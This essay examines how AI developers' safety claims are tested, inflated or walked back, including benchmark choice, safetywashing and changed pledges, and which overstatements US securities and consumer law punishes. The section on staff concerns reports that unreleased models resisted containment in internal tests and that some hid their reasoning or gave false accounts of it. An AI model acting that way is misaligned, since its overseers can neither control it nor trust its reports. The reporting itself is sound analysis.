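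| Benchmark | What a high score means | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The model completes little of a harmful task | Llama-3.1-8B |
| InjecAgent | The model ignores malicious instructions hidden in its data | GPT-4.1-nano |
| R-Judge (one of its measures) | The model recognizes harmless behavior as harmless | o3-mini |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm but correctly classified only 4 percent of the harmless records on R-Judge. The benchmarks measure different things, so they could all be accurate. But the developer of each of the three models could truthfully claim that it was the safest on a recognized test.

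R-Judge's main score gives models credit for spotting unsafe behavior but no direct credit for recognizing safe behavior. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models R-Judge tested.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks defined in advance, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Such rates can hide large differences in how often users receive harmful answers. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused about 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95 percent of hateful ones, so it would pass both tests if the pass mark were 95 percent. But the paper's method, which accounts for how often users make each kind of request, implies about 1 harmful answer about self-harm and about 7 hateful answers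 per 100,000 requests of all kinds.

A developer has good reasons to choose its own tests. It knows what its model can do and which safeguards it added, while an outsider might waste weeks testing for dangers the model is too weak to pose. The developer can also limit its freedom to choose by publishing the tests and pass marks before it sees any results. Several leading developers have published such policies, although they can revise them later.

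### Who pays for a mistake

If Docket misses a risky clause, the law firm that bought it loses money and may sue or leave. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may have had no dealings with its developer.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, mostly to strangers. Another month of testing would prevent this but cost the developer $20 million in lost sales. Testing would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, so it is worth doing for society as a whole. But if the developer would lose only $200 million through lawsuits and lost business, testing would save it an expected $10 million, less than the lost sales, so it has a reason to release the model now.

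This calculation leaves out the commercial value of a reputation for safety. If the disaster would also cost the developer $300 million in lost trust, the average saving from extra testing rises to $25 million and the testing pays for itself. Banks, hospitals and governments have reason to prefer a careful supplier, and researchers who care about safety may refuse to work for a careless developer.

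Investors may value caution too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

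This is some evidence against the idea that caution always hurts a company in the market. But it is only one case, and investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic had a model powerful enough to need holding back. Nolan also notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so it needed to repair its reputation.

By Stein's argument, managers have the same reason to inflate safety claims as capability claims if investors will pay more for a safer company. Reputation encourages real care only if outsiders eventually learn which companies were careful. They learn this fairly quickly when failures are common, but may never learn it when the risk is a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening.

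### When better capability looks like better safety

A developer can also publish an accurate safety score and still give the wrong impression of why it improved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. The paper combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean the capability and safety rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

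| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
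| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general capability. For example, a model that knows more facts will usually repeat fewer misconceptions, whether or not anyone worked on its honesty.

Suppose a developer trains a larger model and its truthfulness score rises from 60 to 75. If other equally capable models typically score 74, the developer's safety work probably accounts for only about one point of the improvement. A press release announcing a 15-point safety gain would mislead readers about how much that work achieved, even though the score did rise by 15 points.

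Ren and colleagues cite a case in which Google DeepMind reported better results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety improvement. That part mainly checks whether a model can answer questions when the text contains the answer, and the benchmark's creators had included it for comparison. Google DeepMind may simply have misread the benchmark. Ren and colleagues list public relations as one cause of safetywashing, but also blame researchers who relabel ordinary work to win safety grants.

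If a hospital's AI system stops inventing drug doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer regardless of which team deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but they argue that this doesn't show overall risk has fallen, because the models that did best on truthfulness also tended to know more that could help someone build a weapon. However, the weapons benchmark measures only what a model knows, not whether it would share that knowledge.

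Later work suggests that researchers can design safety tests whose scores won't rise with capability alone. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, the main R-Judge score still had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability, which would let readers judge how much of a gain to credit to safety work.

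### Safety promises that companies changed

Test results describe a model as it is now, but many safety claims are promises about what a company will do later, and several developers have changed such promises.

| Developer | Earlier wording | What changed | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for research on controlling superhuman AI | May 2024: dissolved the team it had promised this to | To spread the work across its research groups |
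| OpenAI | December 2023: only models with a remaining risk of "medium" or below "can be deployed" | April 2025: it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | To respond to changes in the risks posed by other developers |
| Google | 2018: no weapons whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | February 2025: replaced the ban with "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
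| Anthropic | September 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: dropped the automatic pause | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front |

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its safety team was especially hard to check. It ran for four years, until 2027, with no yearly amounts, and only OpenAI could count the computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned ten months into the pledge, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. Even so, OpenAI could have fallen far behind without yet breaking the pledge, because it had until 2027 to meet it. Customers would notice within days if a company failed to release a promised model, but they can't tell when promised research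 hasn't been done.

A more recent dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said these leaders all reported to its head of safety. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team, and it doesn't show that OpenAI was doing less work on these risks.

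Anthropic's change is clearer because the company published both versions of its policy. According to TIME, the new policy says Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe is serious, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when the stricter promise was earning it credit for caution. The company nonetheless delayed a release nine months after weakening the promise.

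Three of the four reasons in the table involve rivals or competition, as Shleifer's account of ethics under competition would predict. Changing a promise openly is not deceptive, and a policy written before anyone understood the technology may deserve revision. But someone who chose a job or supported a law because of the original promise can't easily reverse that decision.

Kept promises also get less attention. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the method of assessment beforehand, so it had less room to change the goal later.

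### What staff say about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

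The companies' leaders had publicly acknowledged safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research had quoted an essay by Amodei warning that progress was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The leaders' and employees' accounts differed mainly in how specific they were. Leaders warned about the pace of the whole industry, while staff described particular models that their own employers couldn't control. Several employees also said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared they would put profit first.

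OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. As Axios reported them, neither response addressed whether the staff's descriptions of the models were accurate.

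The report is limited evidence. Two dozen people are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had worked with the models themselves. But staff who own shares could lose money if their warnings alarmed investors, which is a reason to take the warnings seriously.

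Six days later Anthropic announced its delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in general release. By Anthropic's reasoning, such a pause addresses only part of the danger, because a model can cause harm even when only the company is using it.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that developers talk up the danger of AI because it makes their products sound powerful. Investors may take a warning that a model is too dangerous to release as a sign that it is very capable. Frightened lawmakers may also pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction partly to bring in rules that would hold back competitors who give their models away.

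Some evidence suggests that warning about AI's dangers can benefit a company commercially. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of fears about misuse, which brought it a great deal of publicity. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within two weeks in 2026 both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's shares also rose after it announced a delay.

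Even a sincere warning can serve a company's interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers. If so, the world needs careful developers, and Anthropic presents itself as one.

Several other facts, however, are hard to explain if the charge is true. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Academic researchers with no AI products to sell have given similar warnings. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 affected real organizations and brought both companies unwelcome attention. If the warnings were mainly advertising, staff speaking anonymously would probably be calmer than their bosses, but those who spoke to Axios were more alarmed.

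Warnings often contain capability claims, which makes part of the dispute easier to settle. Security experts with access to a model can test the claim "Our model can break into secure networks." If they repeatedly fail to reproduce the dangerous abilities that developers describe, the critics are probably right. A safety claim such as "Our safeguards will stop criminals from using it" remains hard to test. A company could exaggerate both kinds of claim to appear powerful and responsible.

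Lobbying can also be evidence of a company's motives. A company that wants to shut out small rivals can be expected to favor licenses and paperwork with high fixed costs, and to resist limits that apply mainly to the largest developers. Johnson reports that Anthropic urged the federal government to provide for pauses in AI training. A pause would restrict Anthropic but could also protect its lead. Better evidence of its motives would be which companies it wanted the rule to cover and whether it kept supporting the rule when a pause would help a competitor.

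Internal records would be the most direct evidence. Executives are exaggerating the danger if they privately put the chance of disaster far below what they say in public, and overstating safety if their own risk assessments are more alarming than their public statements. Investigators would need records written before the public statements, because executives who expect someone to read their messages may write what they want that reader to believe.

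## Which overstatements are illegal

Investors who suspect a company of lying seldom have the internal records that would show whether it did. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, an American law from 1995, they usually can't demand those records until a judge has decided that their complaint describes a likely fraud in enough detail. Judges dismiss many suits at that stage. Whether a suit survives depends heavily on the kind of statement the company made, because courts treat a precise claim about the present very differently from a boast, a forecast or silence.

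Most such suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against fraud in buying and selling securities such as shares. The SEC adopted it in 1942.

### What investors must prove

Garnett (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, lists six things that an investor suing under the rule must show:

1. The company misstated a material fact, or left one out in a way that made its own statement misleading.
2. It acted with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth.
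3. The deception had a connection with buying or selling securities.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) explains that for uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter. A 10 percent chance that Larkfield will lose a customer that accounts for half its sales is therefore more likely to be material than a 90 percent chance that it will lose a tiny one. Velikodny also says the SEC treats statements about AI as automatically material in many contexts. Courts do not go that far. A brewery that exaggerates what its customer service chatbot can do has probably not misled anyone about the value of its shares.

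The last two requirements limit how much investors can recover. Suppose an investor buys Larkfield shares at $50 after reading that Docket catches 96 percent of risky clauses. A newspaper then reveals that Docket catches only 60 percent in long contracts, and the shares fall to $40. If bad news about the whole software industry caused $4 of that fall, the investor can recover at most $6 a share.

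Rule 10b-5 applies to any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange, so prosecutors could charge the founder of Nate, a private start-up, with securities fraud. But investors in private companies find it harder to sue as a group. Courts presume that people who buy shares on an efficient stock market relied on the company's public statements, because the market price reflects those statements. Private shares have no such price, so each investor normally has to show that they relied on the false statement.

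The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5 without proving that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. It can also use other laws that require only negligence, as it did against Presto. Only people who bought or sold the securities can bring private suits under the rule. If a model harms a hospital that has never owned shares in the model's developer, the hospital has no claim under Rule 10b-5, even if the developer's safety claims were false.

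### Boasts

Courts dismiss legal claims based on puffery, or vague praise, because they assume that reasonable investors don't rely on it. In August 2026, Garnett, a federal judge in New York, applied this reasoning to AI safety in a case against the health company CVS.

CVS owns the insurer Aetna, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of the US government's health insurance for people over 65. These plans can require patients to get approval before some treatments, a practice called prior authorization. The pension funds suing CVS say it used AI to refuse care patients needed, and that it hid how much this contributed to profits.

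In December 2023 Karen Lynch, then chief executive, said that Aetna was "committed to responsible AI". Garnett held that investors could not sue over this statement because they had not identified any widely accepted meaning of "responsible", or any measure that could prove the statement false. She called such statements opinion or puffery.

The pension funds also argued that CVS had falsely claimed to comply with Medicare's rules. They pointed out that patients who appealed refusals won 91 percent of the time. Garnett replied that patients may have appealed only when they had strong cases, and found that the funds had not shown any illegal use of AI.

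A developer is therefore fairly well protected if it says "we take safety extremely seriously", but not if it says "we test every model for privacy leaks before release", because a single untested model would make that second statement false. In a similar case, the SEC fined the fund manager BNY Mellon $1.5 million under a law on investment advisers. According to Velikodny, the firm had implied that every investment in certain funds had gone through an ethical and environmental quality review, when many had no such review on record.

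Safety claims can also be specific enough to get a company sued. The SEC accused the mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. Engineers have established ways to measure whether a dam is stable. AI researchers have nothing comparable for "responsible" or "safe", so an AI company's claims to be either are harder to disprove. If the industry adopted a standard definition, investors could then give a court the measure that Garnett found missing.

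### Honest opinions

The pharmacy company Omnicare told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over some of them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, managers could not share an opinion without guaranteeing it.

An opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact, as in "we believe Docket is the best because it alone reads handwriting" when a rival's program reads handwriting too. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. The court's example in *Omnicare* was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. That case concerned documents for a share sale, but appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

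A developer that announces, "We believe this model is safe to release," is probably acting lawfully if it ran serious tests and its experts agreed, even if the model later causes a disaster. But the same statement could mislead investors about how the company reached its view if it ran no tests or its safety team had advised against the release.

The developer would not have to report every internal doubt. The court said that investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion, and gave the example of one junior lawyer who disagrees with six senior colleagues. By that reasoning, the worried employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 would matter much more in court if they had led the safety tests than if they had only heard about them.

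### Predictions

The 1995 law gives predictions extra protection, known as a safe harbor. Congress feared that companies would stop publishing forecasts if shareholders sued whenever one failed. A listed company can use the safe harbor in either of two ways:

- It labels the statement as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings about what could prevent it from coming true.
- The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false.

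Recklessness is not enough for liability under the second test. Because the law joins the two tests with "or", many courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect even a prediction that the speaker knew was false. Some judges avoid this result by finding that a warning isn't meaningful if it describes a problem as only a possibility when the company already has it.

The safe harbor does not bind the SEC, and it does not cover private companies or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also does not protect a claim about the present that a company attaches to a forecast. If a company says "Docket already handles six languages and will handle twelve by next summer," the safe harbor can cover the forecast, but the claim about six languages is a misstatement if Docket handles only four.

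The lawsuit over Google's AI model Gemini 3.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to sue over a prediction. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026) describes the complaint against Google's parent company, Alphabet. On May 19, 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai told a developer conference that the model was "showing great improvements" and would arrive in June. On June 3, he repeated the June forecast to investors with the words "we expect."

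Google didn't release the model. On July 16 Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule and had changed the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Alphabet's main shares fell 4.4 percent that day. At the end of September, Reuters reported that Google no longer planned to release the model.

An investor, Chris Stewart, sued on October 2, alleging that Alphabet hid disappointing training results that would significantly delay the launch. But the only setback he cites a source for happened in late June, after both of Pichai's statements. To defeat the safe harbor's second test, he would have to prove that Pichai already knew the June date was wrong.

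"Great improvements" is probably too vague to help Stewart, unless internal tests showed the model getting worse. His best argument may be that Pichai spoke to investors on June 3, with less than four weeks of the month left. The people training the model must have known a good deal by then about whether it would be ready by the end of the month, and their messages could show what they had told him. Stewart can't demand those messages unless the court lets his complaint proceed.

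Glancy Law, one of the firms representing Stewart, has since widened the accusations against Alphabet. Its notice, *Alphabet Inc* (2026), covers investors who bought shares as late as October 28, when Alphabet reported disappointing search revenue. The shares fell 12.6 percent the next day. The firm now also alleges that Alphabet hid how much less money it made from searches in AI Mode, its AI-powered search service. The firm does not explain whether it amended Stewart's complaint or filed another. The new allegation concerns what was already happening to the business, so the safe harbor may be less of an obstacle.

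On December 5, EconoTimes' *Rosen Law Firm Announces Alphabet Class Action Over June 2026 Offerings* (2026) reported a suit by investors who bought newly issued Alphabet securities in June. They say Alphabet warned that certain problems might hurt its results when it already had those problems. People who buy in an offering can often sue under a different law that doesn't require scienter. In September, a judge let investors in a nursing home company proceed with claims under that law but dismissed their other claims because they had not adequately alleged scienter, according to Mealey's *Partial Dismissal Granted In Investors’ Suit Alleging Improper Medicare Billing* (2026).

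All the claims against Alphabet are still allegations. Investors had until December 1 to apply to lead the case that Glancy Law describes.

### What managers knew

A false statement of present fact does not break Rule 10b-5 if the speaker made an honest mistake. If Larkfield's chief executive says that Docket works with no human involvement, and she has never heard of the contractors, investors have no fraud claim against her. They probably do have a claim if she approves the contractors' invoices every month. Honest mistakes are excluded because fraud is a serious accusation, and a company that had to pay for every mistake would be insuring its shareholders against bad management.

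The 1995 law makes scienter hard to allege as well as to prove. Investors must describe facts that make guilty knowledge at least as likely as any innocent explanation. They can point to a motive and an opportunity to deceive, or to strong circumstantial evidence that managers lied or were reckless. Garnett describes recklessness as a state of mind close to actual intent and much worse than ordinary carelessness.

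Courts in New York don't count the incentives that Stein described as a motive, because nearly all managers want their company to look profitable. The manager must have had a concrete personal benefit, such as selling their own shares at an inflated price. An investor who sues therefore needs evidence about particular people, even if economists can predict that a certain kind of company will exaggerate more often.

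One of the claims against CVS failed for lack of such evidence. The pension funds alleged that CVS had based its 2024 financial forecast on data from 2020, when the pandemic kept many patients away from medical care. Two former employees supported this allegation, and one recalled seeing a presentation from "the CFO's group" that used the 2020 figures.

Garnett assumed for the sake of argument that the data were out of date, but she still dismissed the claim. Neither employee had dealt personally with Lynch or Thomas Cowhey, who became chief financial officer in October 2023. The funds could not say who had made the presentation, whether it was a draft, or whether the chief financial officer had seen it. One employee said it was "no secret" that the company's modeling had problems, but the judge found this statement too vague.

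An AI developer's staff could easily be in the same position. An engineer may know that a benchmark score is misleading without knowing whether anyone told the chief executive. A company whose executives avoid asking about bad results is harder to sue than one whose executives read every report, unless the danger was so obvious that ignoring it was reckless.

### Silence and half-truths

Companies have no general duty to tell investors everything important. In *Macquarie*, investors complained that a company had not disclosed the threat to its oil storage business from a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. They have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the court's example, a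 child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission by saying nothing about it, but tells a half-truth by saying only that he had dessert.

The justices based this on the wording of the rule, which prohibits leaving out facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading. Also, if every silence could count as fraud, companies might bury investors in trivial information to protect themselves. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking a disclosure requirement.

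The surviving claims against CVS depend on this distinction. CVS told investors that its higher income was "primarily driven" by the effects of the pandemic, strong underlying performance and membership growth. It did not mention savings from prior authorization and AI. A Senate investigation later found internal estimates that refusing prior authorization requests had saved $1.1 billion. Garnett held that once CVS explained its success, it had to include the other main causes. An executive also said everything was "fully baked in" to the 2024 forecast, while CVS was allegedly phasing out AI tools that had helped its earlier results.

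This claim passed the scienter test even though it partly concerned the same forecast as the failed claim about old data. The savings were so large that Garnett thought Lynch, Cowhey and the previous finance chief, Shawn Guertin, must have known about them. Lynch had told investors in 2021 that the company was using AI to simplify prior authorization. The Senate investigators had obtained hundreds of thousands of internal documents, so the pension funds had evidence that most investors lack at this stage.

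CVS is accused of the reverse of AI washing, giving its AI too little credit. It is unclear how much credit the AI deserved. The Senate report said that AI mainly reduced administrative costs, and that the tools could approve requests but not refuse them on their own. CVS had expected one AI project aimed at medical costs to save $77.3 million over three years, far less than $1.1 billion.

Another judge had reached a different result in a case against the education company ITT, which attributed its success to high enrollment without mentioning aggressive sales tactics. Garnett distinguished that case because CVS had seemed to list every main cause. The difference is small, and it gives companies a reason to explain less. If Larkfield announces that a new design raised Docket's accuracy, but the real cause is that test questions had leaked into the training data, investors might be able to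 sue under the CVS ruling. They would have a much weaker case if Larkfield published the score with no explanation.

Judge Garnett's ruling did not decide whether CVS deceived anyone. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. Garnett refused on October 6 to reconsider her decision, according to *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*, a page by the pension funds' lawyers, BLB&G. The two sides have until June 4, 2027, to gather evidence.

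### The claims against Microsoft

A case against Microsoft will probably also depend on whether investors can connect what the company left out to what it said. *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI* (Romero, 2026) reports that a police and fire pension fund sued Microsoft and four of its executives on June 12, 2026. The fund says that Microsoft concealed the rising cost of AI and slowing growth at Azure, its cloud computing business. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a fall in Microsoft's shares in January 2026 cut its market value by $357 billion.

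Levi & Korsinsky's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (2026), a law firm's notice to investors, lists what Microsoft allegedly hid between May 2025 and January 2026:

- its AI assistant, Copilot, had many problems, including poor user experience and too little computing power;
- its own leading AI model ranked well below competitors on several benchmarks;
- it needed to spend billions more on equipment and divert chips from Azure to improve Copilot;
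- it had failed to turn a significant share of its business software users into paying Copilot customers, and Copilot was losing ground to rivals.

The allegation about chips seems more promising than the one about benchmark rankings. If the rankings were public, Microsoft's silence about them probably didn't change what investors knew, but outsiders could not have known how Microsoft planned to divide its chips between Azure and Copilot. If executives blamed limited chip supply for slower growth at Azure without mentioning that they were diverting chips to Copilot, a court might see a half-truth like the one alleged against CVS. But if they said only that demand for Copilot was strong, Microsoft could argue that this was puffery.

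Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports another suit, in which a shareholder says Microsoft promoted its AI products while it broke copyright law and fell behind other developers. The size of the January share-price fall doesn't prove these claims, because shares also drop when a company honestly reports bad news.

### Consumer law does not require intent

The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or that anyone lost money. It also expects companies to have good evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Larkfield could therefore break consumer law by advertising Docket as fully automatic even if none of its managers knew about the contractors.

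This makes consumer law better suited than Rule 10b-5 to some safety claims. "Your contracts stay private" is a promise to customers about the product they are buying, and the FTC would not need to prove that the chief executive knew about a leak. Consumer law is less likely to cover a company's promise to pause training if its models become too dangerous, because the FTC would have to show that the promise affected whether people used the product. That may be true of some customers, but it is hard to prove.

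Consumer law has weaknesses too. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deceptive practices, although many states let customers sue under their own laws. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the FTC's main ways of recovering customers' money.

By September 30, 2026, the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. It reportedly wanted information about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from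 Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

The FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of anything, and may close the investigation without bringing a case. It can also obtain internal records before it accuses anyone, which shareholders usually can't do. If those records show that a developer described its safeguards incorrectly, the FTC could act even if everyone involved had believed the description.

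### What the rules reward

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to Larkfield's website, assuming that each fact is important enough to be material and that the investors can prove the rest of their case.

| Larkfield's statement | Rule 10b-5 | FTC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Docket works with "no human involvement" | Illegal if managers knew the truth or were reckless | Illegal even if they didn't know |
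| "96 percent", from tests on short leases only | Illegal if managers knew it was misleading or were reckless | Illegal if customers would assume it covers all contracts |
| "The sharpest legal mind in the building" | Legal | Legal |
| Twelve languages by next summer, an honest forecast | Legal | Probably legal if Larkfield had good grounds |
| An outside laboratory "will test every new version" | Legal when made, because Larkfield meant it | Probably illegal to keep advertising it after skipping a test |
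| Nothing about the mixed-up files | Legal | Usually legal |

A lawyer who wanted only to keep Larkfield out of court would tell it to delete the 96 percent figure and keep the line about the sharpest legal mind. Vague claims, predictions and silence are all legally safer than specific statements about the present, which customers and investors can check most easily. The advice would be similar for safety claims, because lawyers can compare hundreds of sentences in a detailed system card with internal records but can check almost nothing in a phrase like "committed to responsible AI".

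The best defense of these rules is that harsher ones would make companies say less. Suppose Larkfield thinks it has a 70 percent chance of reaching twelve languages, and that publishing this forecast would get it fundraising terms worth an extra $2 million. If it had to pay investors $10 million whenever a forecast failed, publishing would cost it $3 million on average, which is more than it would gain. It would therefore keep the forecast to itself, and investors would know less about the company.

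There is some evidence for this. The accounting researchers Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found that technology companies published more forecasts in the year after the 1995 law took effect. But the industry was booming at the time, which may have given managers more good news to predict.

Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from publishing test results. In Verrecchia's model, if the risk of a lawsuit, even a mistaken one, raised the cost of publishing from 10 to 20, companies would withhold scores below 40 instead of only those below 20.

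This argument is stronger for forecasts than for the rest of the design. Some honest forecasts will turn out wrong, but Larkfield can check whether people read its customers' contracts before it claims that they don't. Protecting boasts does little to inform anyone. The current rules already discourage detail, because a developer takes on more legal risk by publishing its test results than by praising its own caution. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring some disclosures, since a company can't avoid liability by dropping a statement that the law requires.

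## What frontier developers must disclose

Frontier developers have two main legal duties to disclose information about themselves. Securities law requires a company to inform investors before it sells shares to the public. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish or report certain safety information, whether or not they sell shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its documents show what a developer discloses under securities law and what it discloses only under AI laws.

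### What goes into a prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a Form S-1 with the SEC. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company and the share offer to buyers. The company must explain its business, its legal disputes, who controls it and how it will spend the money it raises. It must include audited yearly accounts, though figures for the latest quarters can be unaudited. It must also list its risk factors, the main things that could make the shares a bad investment.

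These rules don't mention AI safety. A developer generally has to disclose a failed safety test only if the failure is material, for example because it could delay a product or lead to lawsuits.

SEC staff comment on draft prospectuses but do not vouch for the final version. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

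Companies can also go through much of this review in private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft. The public first saw the document on October 26, less than four weeks before trading began. OpenAI has also submitted a draft confidentially, but it postponed its listing and so hasn't yet had to publish one.

### Why errors in a prospectus are easier to punish

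Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Buyers in a public offering can instead sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, and need only show that the S-1 contained a material misstatement or half-truth, or left out a material fact that the rules required. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they prove they took reasonable care to check. Anthropic's offering had 22 such banks, each with a reason to question the company's claims before repeating them to buyers.

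Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 also covers some pure omissions, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*.

Suppose Larkfield sells ten million shares at $20 each, and its prospectus repeats, as an honest mistake, that Docket works with no human involvement. When a newspaper reveals that Docket relies on contractors, the shares fall to $14. The buyers have no claim under Rule 10b-5, but under Section 11 they can recover up to $6 a share, or $60 million, minus any part of the fall that Larkfield can prove had another cause.

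The law is stricter here because the company is taking buyers' money, it knows far more than they do, and there is no market price yet to guide them. Strictness should also reduce exaggeration. In the simplified model of Larkfield's managers, who inflated their results by 0.3, doubling the penalty for any given exaggeration would halve that to 0.15.

Section 11 covers only the filing, not a chief executive's speech or a system card published later. Buyers must be able to trace their shares to the offering, and they have at most three years to sue. Sincere opinions and puffery get much the same protection as elsewhere. People harmed by a model who bought no shares can't sue under Section 11.

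### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, the longest of the technology filings Mills compared. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and Meta used 15,600.

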